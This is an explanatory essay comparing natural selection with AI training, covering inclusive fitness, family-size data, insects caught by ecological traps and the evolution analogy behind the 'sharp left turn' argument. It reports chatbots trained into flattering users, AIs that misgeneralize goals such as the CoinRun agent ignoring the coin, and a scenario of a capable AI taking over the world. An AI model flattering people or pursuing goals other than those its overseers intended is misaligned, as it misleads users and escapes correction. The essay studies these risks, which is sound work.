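# Why humans do not maximize inclusive fitness, and whether AI training shares the causes

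## What natural selection favours and what people want

Natural selection is the process by which some gene variants become more common because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring or help their relatives to do so. It shaped the human brain along with the rest of the body. Yet hardly anyone aims to spread their genes. People want food, company, sex, status and very often children, and many who could raise five children stop at one or two.

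Biologists and psychologists have proposed several causes for this gap. It also interests researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), because AIs are usually built by training, which resembles natural selection in one respect. Both processes shape a mind by responding only to results, and nobody writes down the mind's goals. If selection produced people who want something other than what it favoured, training may produce AIs that want something other than what it rewarded. How far the comparison holds depends on why the gap arose in people.

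### Inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, is the standard measure of what selection favours in an individual. It is the individual's effect on the number of gene copies that reach later generations, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its relatives. Hamilton's definition, which Birch quotes in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, starts from the adult offspring an individual produces, removes the effects of others' help or harm, and adds the individual's effects on its neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. A woman's nephews count towards her inclusive fitness only to the extent that her help caused them to be born or to survive.

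Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of additional offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene variant in one is also present in the other through a common ancestor. Suppose a woman forgoes one child to help her sister, who then raises three more than she would have alone. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the one child given up, and selection favours the help. For a cousin, with a relatedness of 1/8, *rb* is 0.375, and selection works against it. Relatedness concerns only the variants that differ between members of a breeding population, so a chimpanzee is not close kin in Hamilton's sense, even though it shares most of its genes with humans.

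The rule also works with measurements from the field. Long-tailed tits are small birds, some of which help to raise a relative's brood, and *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports the quantities needed to test the rule on them, counting sons only. A helper adds about 0.29 surviving sons to the brood, and at an average relatedness of 0.16 that makes 0.047 gene equivalents. The helped father's better survival adds about 0.001 more. On the other side, helping lowers the helper's own chance of survival, which costs it 0.029 in sons it would have had later. So the benefit outweighs the cost, though by a margin that no bird could plausibly work out. (The simple form of the rule assumes that the effects of different acts add up. Where they do not, as Levin and Grafen explain in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, biologists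 can rewrite the rule. One option is to put statistical estimates in place of its terms, and another is to keep *b* and *c* as they are and use a more complex measure of relatedness.)

Selection is also comparative, because a gene spreads by increasing its share of the gene pool. In a 1963 passage reprinted in *Extended inclusive fitness theory*, Hamilton wrote that a gene spreads if the behaviour it causes adds to the gene pool a handful of genes containing it "in higher concentration than does the gene-pool itself". If a couple has three children in a population where couples average five, they have more than replaced themselves, but their gene variants are still becoming rarer. A large population is therefore weak evidence that people do what selection favours, although *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts the size of the human population as a success by that standard.

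### Carrying out adaptations

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, predicted that organisms would evolve to behave so that each one "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". As the word "appears" indicates, the prediction is about how the animal behaves, not what goes on in its head.

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because of its past effects, and an organism executes it by doing what the trait disposes it to do. Their reason, which LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes at more length, is that selection cannot tailor behaviour to a particular organism in a particular situation. It can only make some inherited dispositions more common than others, according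 to how they affected reproduction on average among earlier bearers.

Beavers show the difference between what selection favours and what an animal pursues. They plug holes when they hear running water. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites studies in which beavers ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced. A beaver that aimed at an intact dam, let alone at descendants, would mend a leak it could see. The sound is a proxy, meaning something an organism pursues or responds to that accompanied the favoured outcome in the past. As long as leaks make noise, responding only to the sound does the beaver no harm.

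### Gradient descent and the two loops

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent sets these parameters. The network processes some training examples, and the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were from the desired ones. For each parameter, the program then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples.

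A network with one parameter, *w*, can illustrate gradient descent. The network multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1, and the training example pairs an input of 2 with a target output of 6. The output is 2, so the error is 4 and the loss, if it is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step of 0.05 times the slope, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large language model adjusts billions of parameters at once in the same way. Levinstein's *A conceptual guide to transformers* describes gradient descent, with backpropagation used to find the slopes, as the generic method across machine learning. An explainer from the publisher Manning describes the method as greedy and local because it follows the slope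 at the current point, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

An update strengthens whatever internal arrangement would have lowered the loss on those examples, without reference to the network's goals. That arrangement might amount to aiming at the intended result or at something that happened to accompany it.

A slow outer loop can shape a learner, which then learns quickly in an inner loop. For animals, the outer loop is selection on genes over many generations, and the inner loop is learning within a single lifetime. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander uses the example of a slice of Swiss cheese in the fridge. His hunger came from evolution, but he worked out for himself that opening the fridge would satisfy it. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only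 genes carry information forward.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, is largely the source of the argument that AIs may not want what their training rewarded, because humans do not want what selection favoured. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) notes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, then asks why selection did not produce creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. Such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would have no use for condoms.

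Yudkowsky attributes the gap between what selection favours and what people want to the order in which animals' abilities evolved. Animals learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason abstractly. No animal then could foresee that eating fat in autumn would lead to young the following summer, so selection favoured brains that found fat rewarding in itself. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. That took a much smaller change than rebuilding motivation around a single goal. Selection by one criterion therefore left people with many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

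That essay is about people, but in 2022 Yudkowsky applied its lesson to AI in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from machines more capable than humans. He argues that training a system hard on an exact loss function does not give it an internal representation of that function that it keeps pursuing in new environments. His evidence is humans, the only known case of an outer loop producing general intelligence. In his account, failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the target in every training situation and departs from it elsewhere. Abilities should therefore carry over to new situations better than goals do, as when people reached the Moon while drifting away from reproduction.

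Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls this case "the central analogy". Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They cannot do either for the sake of fitness because they cannot form the concept. Humans can, but they still do not make fitness their goal, and they even invented condoms. Soares expects a similar moment in AI, a "sharp left turn" when a system's skills extend far beyond its training but its apparent good behaviour does not.

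The comparison became the main argument of the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A passage quoted in Hanson's critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), describes the link between an AI's training and its eventual concerns as "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". The older claim was that the AI's goal will differ from the training target, and this passage adds that engineers cannot predict in advance how it will differ. The book's supplement gives existing chatbots as an example. Training has often rewarded them for flattering users, and the training data do not clearly separate helping people from getting them to say they were helped. Some chatbots now flatter even users who are losing touch with reality.

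In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022), Soares asks that two claims be kept separate. He treats the first, that people do not literally pursue inclusive fitness, as uncontroversial. He thinks there is more room for argument about the second, that a future run by AIs would be bad if they cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. The human case bears directly on the first claim. The second needs further premises about how powerful the AI is and how far its aims have drifted, and many critics reject the comparison before they reach those premises.

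### Two kinds of divergence

The claim that humans do not maximize inclusive fitness is about both motive and behaviour. People do not hold inclusive fitness as a goal, and they leave fewer copies of their genes than they could with the means they have.

Soares uses thought experiments to test whether people have inclusive fitness as their goal. One is whether you would agree to die now if you were replaced by something that would use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Another is whether you would stop loving your children if they moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. Someone whose goal was inclusive fitness would gladly accept the first offer and mourn the second change as a near-total loss. Most people, presumably, would do neither. Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have produced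 it already. This shows how a creature in the environment where it evolved can lack the goal entirely and still behave much as if it had it, as squirrels do when they bury nuts each autumn.

People lacked the goal of maximizing inclusive fitness long before birth rates fell. Even a mother of ten in the seventeenth century knew nothing about inclusive fitness, so the pill and the cost of city housing cannot explain why people lack the goal. If genes could never have specified such a goal, that was as true in 1700 as in 1950, so it cannot by itself explain why families became smaller in between. The missing goal may still have been a precondition for smaller families, since people who cared only about their genes would have used contraception very differently. Having the goal would not have guaranteed that people maximized their fitness, either. Yudkowsky remarks in his 2007 essay that an agent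 set on maximizing fitness, without detailed knowledge of what raises it, "would fall flat on its face".

*AGI Ruin* draws on both divergences. It says in one list item that humans do not explicitly pursue fitness, which concerns motive. In another, it says that human "alignment" with fitness survived the introduction of farming and broke down only later, in a burst of new technology and cultural change. This second claim can only concern behaviour, because people did not have that motive even before farming.

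### Five drivers and three questions

Five causes recur in explanations of the two divergences. First, surroundings can change so that a proxy that once led to offspring no longer does. In machine learning, the equivalent is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Second, genes can specify only so much about an adult mind, because they hold little information and act before the mind has learned anything. This limit is known as the genome bottleneck. Third, individuals learn during life from a reward function, a rule that scores what they do and so determines which behaviours are strengthened, and they may come to want things that no gene specifies. Fourth, people acquire aims and habits from their culture, and these can spread even when they reduce births. Fifth, change can come faster than selection can respond, leaving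 people with dispositions that suited their ancestors.

These five drivers overlap, and all of them operate at once in modern humans. To tell them apart, we need to look at cases where one is missing or acts nearly alone, and ask three questions about each case.

1. Would the divergence have occurred without this driver? If it would have vanished or shrunk greatly, the driver is load-bearing.
2. Has the driver produced divergence by itself, in some species or experiment where the others were absent?
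3. Does AI training contain a counterpart, meaning a feature that works in the same way?

Whether a cause is necessary and whether it is sufficient are separate questions. A fire needs both fuel and a spark, so each is necessary, but neither can start a fire alone. If two sparks land in the same dry barn, either is sufficient to start a fire, so neither is necessary.

The third question depends partly on whether gradient descent is more like natural selection or like learning within a lifetime. *AGI Ruin* treats it as an outer loop, like natural selection. The LessWrong post *Natural selection vs gradient descent* objects that selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule. On this view, a training run looks more like a childhood than like the evolution of a species, and the causes in humans most likely to have counterparts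 in training are those that act within a lifetime.

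## How far people fall short: sperm donation, family size and population growth

The further people fall short of maximizing inclusive fitness, both in what they want and in how many descendants they leave, the more the five drivers have to explain.

### Sperm donation

Sperm donation lets a man have many children with little effort or expense, because other people bear and raise them. A donor's child is as closely related to him as a child he raises himself. The Donor Sibling Registry is a voluntary register that connects families who used the same donor. According to *Ethical sperm donation*, most donors in the registry have a few families at most, but it has documented more than 20 groups of 75 or more half-siblings. Each child has a relatedness of 1/2 to the father, so 75 children amount to 37.5 gene equivalents, compared with one for a father of two.

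Sperm donation can give a man dozens of descendants, yet the UK's sperm bank had to advertise for donors in 2015 (New Statesman, 2015). The bank's head said that of every 100 men who enquired, ten came for screening and perhaps one became a donor, partly because the sperm has to survive freezing and thawing. The number of donors therefore understates the number of willing men. Even so, if men wanted above all to spread their genes, the bank would have had a long waiting list.

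Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, and a pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, discuss possible exceptions in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and to some who have committed crimes to do so, such as Donald Cline, an American fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to inseminate patients. TekhneMakre agrees that such men probably count as pursuing fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare. The two disagree about Elon Musk. Cannell describes him as on track for very high fitness without seeming to aim at it. TekhneMakre replies that Musk could have far more children by donating sperm, and so is plainly not trying hard.

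Sperm donation is better evidence about men's motives than about how many descendants a typical man could have. Most men pass up the opportunity to donate without regret. But demand for donor sperm is limited, so if every man volunteered, the average donor would gain few descendants. To measure how far behaviour falls short of maximizing fitness, we need to look at ordinary families.

### Family size where many children die

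Having fewer children can increase parents' fitness, because food, time and money are limited and each additional child leaves less for the others. Suppose a couple could have six births with 60% of the children surviving, ten with 40%, or fourteen with 25%. They would average 3.6, 4 or 3.5 surviving children, so selection would favour ten births over fourteen. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where quality means the ability to survive and reproduce. Many birds adjust the number of eggs they lay to the conditions, which tends to maximize the number of surviving young. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) argues that humans probably have comparable adaptations.

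The best evidence that people come close to the optimum is from the Dogon of Mali, a farming people with high child mortality. The most common number of live births a Dogon woman has in her life is ten, according to *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People*. When an American aid agency made condoms and cheap hormonal contraceptives available in 2010, there was no demand in rural areas. Strassmann and Gillespie studied Dogon families as they grew, and reported in 2002 that 83% of the women had the number of births that maximized how many of their children survived to age ten. Each additional child in a family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%.

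Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, call the Dogon result unusual because they knew of no other study that had found actual family sizes to be optimal. The Dogon sample was also fairly small, although the study's design was better than most. They analyzed national surveys from 27 sub-Saharan African countries, covering 101,195 mothers and 163,827 births. After allowing for the mother's age, height, education, wealth and other circumstances, they found that each additional birth lowered each child's odds of surviving to age five by 14%.

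Another birth slightly lowers the older children's chances of survival, but not enough to leave the mother with fewer surviving children. In the whole sample, 5.9 children survived for every one that died, a survival rate of about 85.5%. Suppose this rate applies to a mother of four, who can then expect 3.42 surviving children. A fifth birth lowers the odds of survival from 5.9 to about 5.07, and the rate to 83.5%. She can then expect 4.18 surviving children, about three quarters of a child more than with four births.

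Lawson and colleagues estimated that the best number of births in Mali was about 14 for tall, educated, wealthy women in towns and about 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. No country in the sample averaged more than 7.3 births per woman. Fewer than 5% of the mothers had more than ten births, so the estimated optimum lies beyond most of the data. The calculation also leaves out deaths in childbirth, the physical reserves that pregnancy uses up and competition between siblings after the age of five. Lawson and colleagues conclude that such effects probably limit family size. The gap between the estimated optimum and actual births is therefore poor evidence that these women could have left many more descendants.

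People also limited their families before modern contraception. Some foraging peoples have long practised infanticide, particularly where parents must carry small children from camp to camp. This may sometimes have raised the parents' fitness, since parents who could not feed two infants might have lost both.

### Family size in rich countries

In rich countries, nearly all children survive and most parents could feed several more. Behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour as an adaptation to circumstances, have tended to assume that people there do not maximize fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that this may be one reason they studied such populations less. But low birth rates alone do not prove that assumption, and some researchers have proposed that small families lead to more descendants in the long run. If parents with two children can give them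 a better education and more money, the couple might eventually have more descendants than a couple with six.

Kaplan and other colleagues tested a version of this idea in a 1995 study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children raised children who were more successful by social standards, but those children did not have more children themselves. Kaplan and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that modern people do not maximize fitness. However, the study did not look beyond the men's children, and it included no women. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson also describe its sampling as opportunistic in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012).

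Goodman and colleagues had much better data. They started with every live birth at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, then excluded people who could not be traced or who had emigrated permanently before age 60, leaving 13,672 people. They used Swedish registers to identify these people's descendants up to 2009. The later generations were still having children, so simply counting descendants would have favoured families that reproduced early.

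They therefore gave each member of the original group a fitness score based on how many more children each of the member's living descendants was likely to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the member and added up the results. For example, a grandchild likely to have 1.2 more children adds 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.3, to the score. The score measures direct fitness, so it excludes help that people gave to their siblings' families.

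People in the group had 1.7 children on average, compared with 3.2 for their parents. The fitness score rose in an almost straight line with the number of children, with no sign of levelling off in the largest families. If having fewer children increased fitness in later generations, the score should have peaked at some moderate number. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the best number of children for fitness was far above the average.

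Small families brought social advantages. People from families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower than people from families of one or two. Some of the advantage was still detectable two generations later, but it did not lead to more descendants.

These data are observational, and the Swedes who had large families may have been healthier or had more help, so the straight line does not prove that any particular couple with two children could have raised six equally well. But a hidden disadvantage of large families would have to be very large to cancel the benefit, since four children would leave more descendants than two unless each left only half as many. The data come from one part of Sweden, where the welfare state helps large families, but studies of other rich countries also found no reproductive benefit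 from having fewer children.

*Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) found that higher-status men in another industrial society had more sex than other men but no more children. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility, which Pérusse estimated from how often the men had intercourse. Without contraception, the higher-status men would presumably have had more children too. The shortfall in behaviour is thus clear in rich countries, but its size is uncertain in the African studies.

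### Counting people or comparing genes

Cannell thinks these individual shortfalls are irrelevant. In many species, only a small fraction of individuals reproduce at all, and selection works through some succeeding while others fail, so he judges the result by the species as a whole. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. For about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world to suit their wants, and this has greatly increased the number of human genes in it. Cannell argues that any gap between those wants and fitness cannot have done much harm.

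He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations built by dinosaurs or elephants. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence against this, because they would also be absent if intelligence capable of building civilizations had hardly ever evolved.

TekhneMakre replies that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, regardless of the pool's total size, and illustrates this with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy helps everyone reproduce slightly more.

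Suppose that 100 individuals in a population of 1,000 each carry one copy of the gene. For simplicity, assume that offspring inherit the gene from a single parent and that each individual would leave exactly one offspring if the gene did not exist. With A, the 100 copies together reduce everyone's reproduction by 10%, but carriers then do 5% better than non-carriers. Non-carriers therefore leave 0.9 offspring each and carriers leave 0.945. With B, the copies raise everyone's reproduction by 10%, but carriers do 5% worse than non-carriers, so non-carriers leave 1.1 offspring each and carriers leave 1.045.

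| | Copies before | Copies after one generation | Population after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 100 | 94.5 | 904.5 | 10% | 10.4% |
| Gene B | 100 | 104.5 | 1,094.5 | 10% | 9.5% |

Gene A becomes rarer in absolute numbers but makes up more of the population, while gene B becomes more numerous but less common relative to its alternative. Over many generations A takes over, even if this drives the species to extinction. Natural selection eliminates B, even though B would count as the more successful gene if we measured success by total numbers.

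TekhneMakre allows that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to grow, as humans have had for thousands of years. But B's share would shrink even then, because B benefits carriers and non-carriers alike.

Another commenter objects that relative share is also an odd measure of success. By that standard, a gene that spread to every member of a species while reducing the population from a million to ten would have a perfect score. Cannell replies that such damaging genes eventually harm the groups that carry them, so selection between groups favours defences. TekhneMakre accepts that such selection exists but considers it far weaker than selection among genes within a species. Cannell also thinks the choice of measure hardly matters, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

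On this last point the Swedish results count against him, because people who stopped at one or two children gave up a larger share of the next generation. Relative share is also the better guide to what shaped human minds, because the dispositions people inherit today are the ones that spread at the expense of alternatives. Cannell's measure instead shows whether a species can thrive when its members do not aim at fitness, and humans have thrived so far.

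He applies that answer to AI as well. If many AIs develop side by side, their individual departures from what people wanted might largely cancel out, as he thinks they have among humans. But he concedes that the comparison with a species fails if the first very capable AI suddenly takes over the world, because the outcome would then depend on that one AI's aims.

### What people care about

Population size also doesn't measure motive, which Soares's thought experiments test. Another concerns the pleasure people take in beautiful scenery and art, which may once have helped our ancestors settle in safe places with plenty of food. Suppose someone offers to replace that pleasure with a device that does the same job better by calculation, without making you less attractive to mates. An agent that cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would probably refuse, and would do so without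 estimating how many grandchildren were at stake. TekhneMakre adds that many people are repelled by the prospect of a humanity made up entirely of copies of themselves, though it would be the perfect outcome for their genes.

Cannell accepts that people lack the explicit goal of maximizing inclusive fitness, but thinks such a goal would be a bad design. The brain runs on about 20 watts and could not work out how each action affects later generations, so an efficient brain has to pursue a complicated set of proxies. This is a good explanation of why people have many desires, but not of why they would turn down the device in Soares's example, which removes the computational problem and leaves only the question of what they value.

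TekhneMakre thinks the missing motive matters because it helps predict what people will do as they become more powerful. Technology has increased the population, but people with almost any goal have a reason to develop technology, so this growth is little evidence of which goal they have. Cannell objects that the argument assumes a future collapse that has not happened, and wants to judge only by the historical record. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are part of that record.

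Humans look more successful under a broader idea of selection, in which it favours anything that tends to persist or be copied, including ideas, tools and even rocks. By that standard, selection favours continued existence, which people do value. They want humanity to survive, and they may one day spread to other stars. But survival is useful for nearly any purpose, so we would expect people to want it whatever they ultimately care about. And selection among genes, which built the brain, does not favour the persistence of the species, as gene A shows.

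Selection also may not have had a single target that people could have missed, because the traits it favours change with circumstances. When soot blackened English trees, selection favoured dark peppered moths over light ones, and when the air became cleaner it favoured light moths again. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Once all their surviving neighbours have the antidote too, making the toxin wastes energy and selection works against it. On this view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. Selection gave people particular desires, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to care for them, and most people still have all three.

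Selection for reproductive success drove both changes in the moths, however. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, and stopped spreading when it no longer did. The objection is more persuasive as an explanation of people's motives. If selection always worked on particular traits, it would never have given people fitness itself as a goal, and it is less surprising that they value art or friendship alongside children.

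TekhneMakre eventually accepted part of this. Natural selection does not plan or prefer one distant future to another, so it makes little sense to say that humans have betrayed its goals. The remaining claim, which does not require evolution to want anything, is that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced a planner that pursues something else.

Cannell and TekhneMakre both know that there are billions of people and that most individuals do not try to maximize their fitness. Much of their dispute is about whether to judge the species or the individual, and whether to count copies of genes or compare their relative shares. More data about humans could not settle this, because the right measure depends on what the comparison is for. If the question is whether selecting for a result produces a mind that aims at it, the individual is the right unit, because only individuals have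 aims.

Other disagreements are factual. One is how many people pursue fitness in earnest, which data from sperm banks and surveys can help answer. Another is whether people could leave more descendants if they tried, which seems to be true of twentieth-century Swedes. A third is whether the human population will decline. World fertility was about 2.3 children per woman when the two were debating in 2023, still slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

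## Changed surroundings: beetles on beer bottles and the human taste for sugar

The most familiar explanation for behaviour that fails to spread people's genes is that the world has changed since their dispositions evolved. This explanation is hard to test on people alone, because they also learn from experience and copy one another. Insects are easier to study because much of their mating and egg-laying behaviour is innate. When that behaviour goes wrong in new surroundings, neither culture nor elaborate learning can be the cause.

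### Beetles and mayflies

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle near Dongara, in Western Australia. Males of this kind fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. Two of the three other bottles nearby also had males on them.

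The two men then ran a small test, which KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) retells. They set four bottles on open ground where passing males could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One beetle held on to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to reflections from small bumps on it. Beer did not attract them, since the bottles were dry and the males did not gather at the mouth. Female beetles are golden brown, dimpled and much bigger than the males, and the bottle had the same colour and texture but was larger still. The test did not vary colour and bumps separately. According to KUNC, Australian beer companies later switched to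 smooth glass and the beetles lost interest, which would suggest that the bumps had attracted them. Interviewed in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz said it was the colour.

Rentz also remembered seeing pieces of many dead beetles around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged the males off. Gwynne's explanation for such mistakes is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by making one occasionally. Reproduction takes far more of a female's energy, and Gwynne had never heard of a female making a mating error.

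Adult mayflies live only briefly, and a female normally lays her packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on the surface of a stream or lake. In *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) report watching six species near Budapest mate over a dry road and lay their eggs on it, where all the eggs died. The creek from which the insects had emerged was one to five metres away.

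To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the landings on a patch ten centimetres square for 30 seconds at a time. At the height of the swarm on one evening in May 1996, 166 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminium foil. A matt black cloth about as dark as the plastic attracted hardly any, so darkness was not the reason. The sheets did not differ in temperature, which ruled out warmth.

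The black plastic polarized light more strongly than the other sheets. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and a water surface reflects mainly those that vibrate horizontally. Mayflies find water by this horizontally polarized light. The degree of polarization was 55% for the black plastic and 31% for dry asphalt, but only 9% for the matt black cloth and 3% for the foil. When the researchers lifted the black sheet and slowly carried it away, the swarm followed it. When they held the sheet upright, so that the reflected light was no longer horizontally polarized, no swarm formed. Mayflies netted over the black plastic and released on another material flew back to the plastic.

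Ripples and shade made the light from the creek patchy, while the light from the road was more uniform. The road also had the open sky that mayflies need for mating, and its warmth kept them active about 15 minutes longer in the evening. So mayflies could find the road more attractive than much of the creek.

### How an ecological trap works

Biologists call a place an ecological trap when animals choose it by a cue that used to lead them somewhere good, but then fail to survive or reproduce there. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) applies the term to asphalt roads at bridges, which attract a creek-dwelling mayfly. The broader term "evolutionary trap" also covers mistakes about mates and food. In the American Midwest, for example, hummingbirds mistook the red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died when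 their beaks touched the wire. The manufacturer stopped using red paint when it learned of the deaths.

Relying on a cue is usually a good design, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a female mayfly would lose 5% of her eggs to the delay if she checked that a surface was wet before laying. Before there were roads, nearly every surface she met that strongly polarized light was water, so checking would have saved almost no eggs. Selection would have favoured laying without checking until roads became so common that more than 5% of the females who didn't check laid on asphalt.

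The mayflies are the clearest evidence that changed surroundings alone can make behaviour diverge from fitness. The females on the road had inherited the same disposition as their ancestors, and it still worked for those that went to the creek, but a female that laid all her eggs on asphalt left no descendants. The beetle evidence is weaker because nobody counted how many offspring the males on the bottles would otherwise have had. In both species, the new object could do harm only because the insect already relied on a cue, as beavers rely on the sound of a leak.

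### Sugar, fat and ice cream

People inherited a liking for sweet, fatty and salty food from ancestors for whom such food was scarce and valuable. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that nothing in ancestral surroundings combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. People evolved to want fruit, honey and cooked gazelle, and ice cream stimulates the same taste buds more strongly than any of these. Similarly, the beer bottle was larger than any female beetle.

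Ice cream is a weak example of people leaving fewer descendants. Heart disease and diabetes mostly strike after people have had their children, so the taste for sugar may have done little to reduce the number of descendants modern people leave, even where it has ruined their health. Contraception is a better example because it separates sex from the births that used to follow. But couples who use contraception know what it does, unlike the beetles, which mistake bottles for mates.

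Yudkowsky uses ice cream mainly to argue that nobody could have predicted people's taste for it. He and Soares imagine aliens who study human evolution and work out that people will crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might then expect people's favourite treat to be bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to illustrate their claim that engineers cannot predict what a trained AI will end up wanting.

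A blogger at Inkhaven, a writing residency, tried the aliens' recipe. The blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat from a company in Vermont, added honey and salt, and served it with bread and crackers to about ten people. Six of them rated the snack and ice cream out of ten in a survey, and both averaged 8.5. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat, and one rated them equally. These results show that the aliens' guess was not absurd, but they are poor evidence of what most people would think, because the tasters had volunteered, the snack was a novelty, and they were comparing it with their memory of ice cream.

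Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets do not sell bear fat. Commenters pointed out that bears are very hard to farm, and one added that pure fat is sickening in large amounts, whereas cream is easier to digest because its fat is dispersed in water. On this view, aliens who thought about farming and digestion for five minutes would have predicted that humans would eat cream and plant sugar, even if they did not predict that humans would freeze them. Another commenter thought such reasoning was much easier in hindsight.

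The blogger seems right that knowing what selection favoured may be enough to predict that people will enjoy a sweet, fatty food if offered one, while predicting which one they will mass-produce takes much more knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the second kind of prediction to be hard, since they worry about what a powerful AI would bring about. But the ice cream example supports a weaker claim than total unpredictability, because the general type of food was foreseeable.

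Pope accepts that people like ice cream because of tastes that evolved without it, but draws a different lesson. Ancestral surroundings contained no ice cream, so selection never had the chance to penalize a liking for it. When a modern person eats some, the brain's reward circuits respond and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. AI developers are in a better position than selection was, because they can see what an AI does in training and decide what to reward. Pope's advice is not to reward AIs for bad actions, though he concedes that this is difficult when the reward function is itself learned and nobody knows its exact shape. (He also objects that modern people are retrained in modern surroundings and not merely redeployed there.)

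A commenter answered that two rules for what to pursue can give the same answer on every training example and different answers about ice cream. Reward on the old examples can't distinguish between the rules, and a deployed AI will eventually meet something its developers left out. Pope's remedy therefore works for the situations that developers think to include. Experiments are needed to find out how many situations they must include and how varied these must be.

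### CoinRun

The best-known experiments of this kind use CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones to play.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game from its screen images. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the network became good at reaching it.

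They then moved the coin to random places in the level and let the network play without further training. It still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward function was correct throughout and gave points only for the coin, but in training, running to the right-hand end earned the same points.

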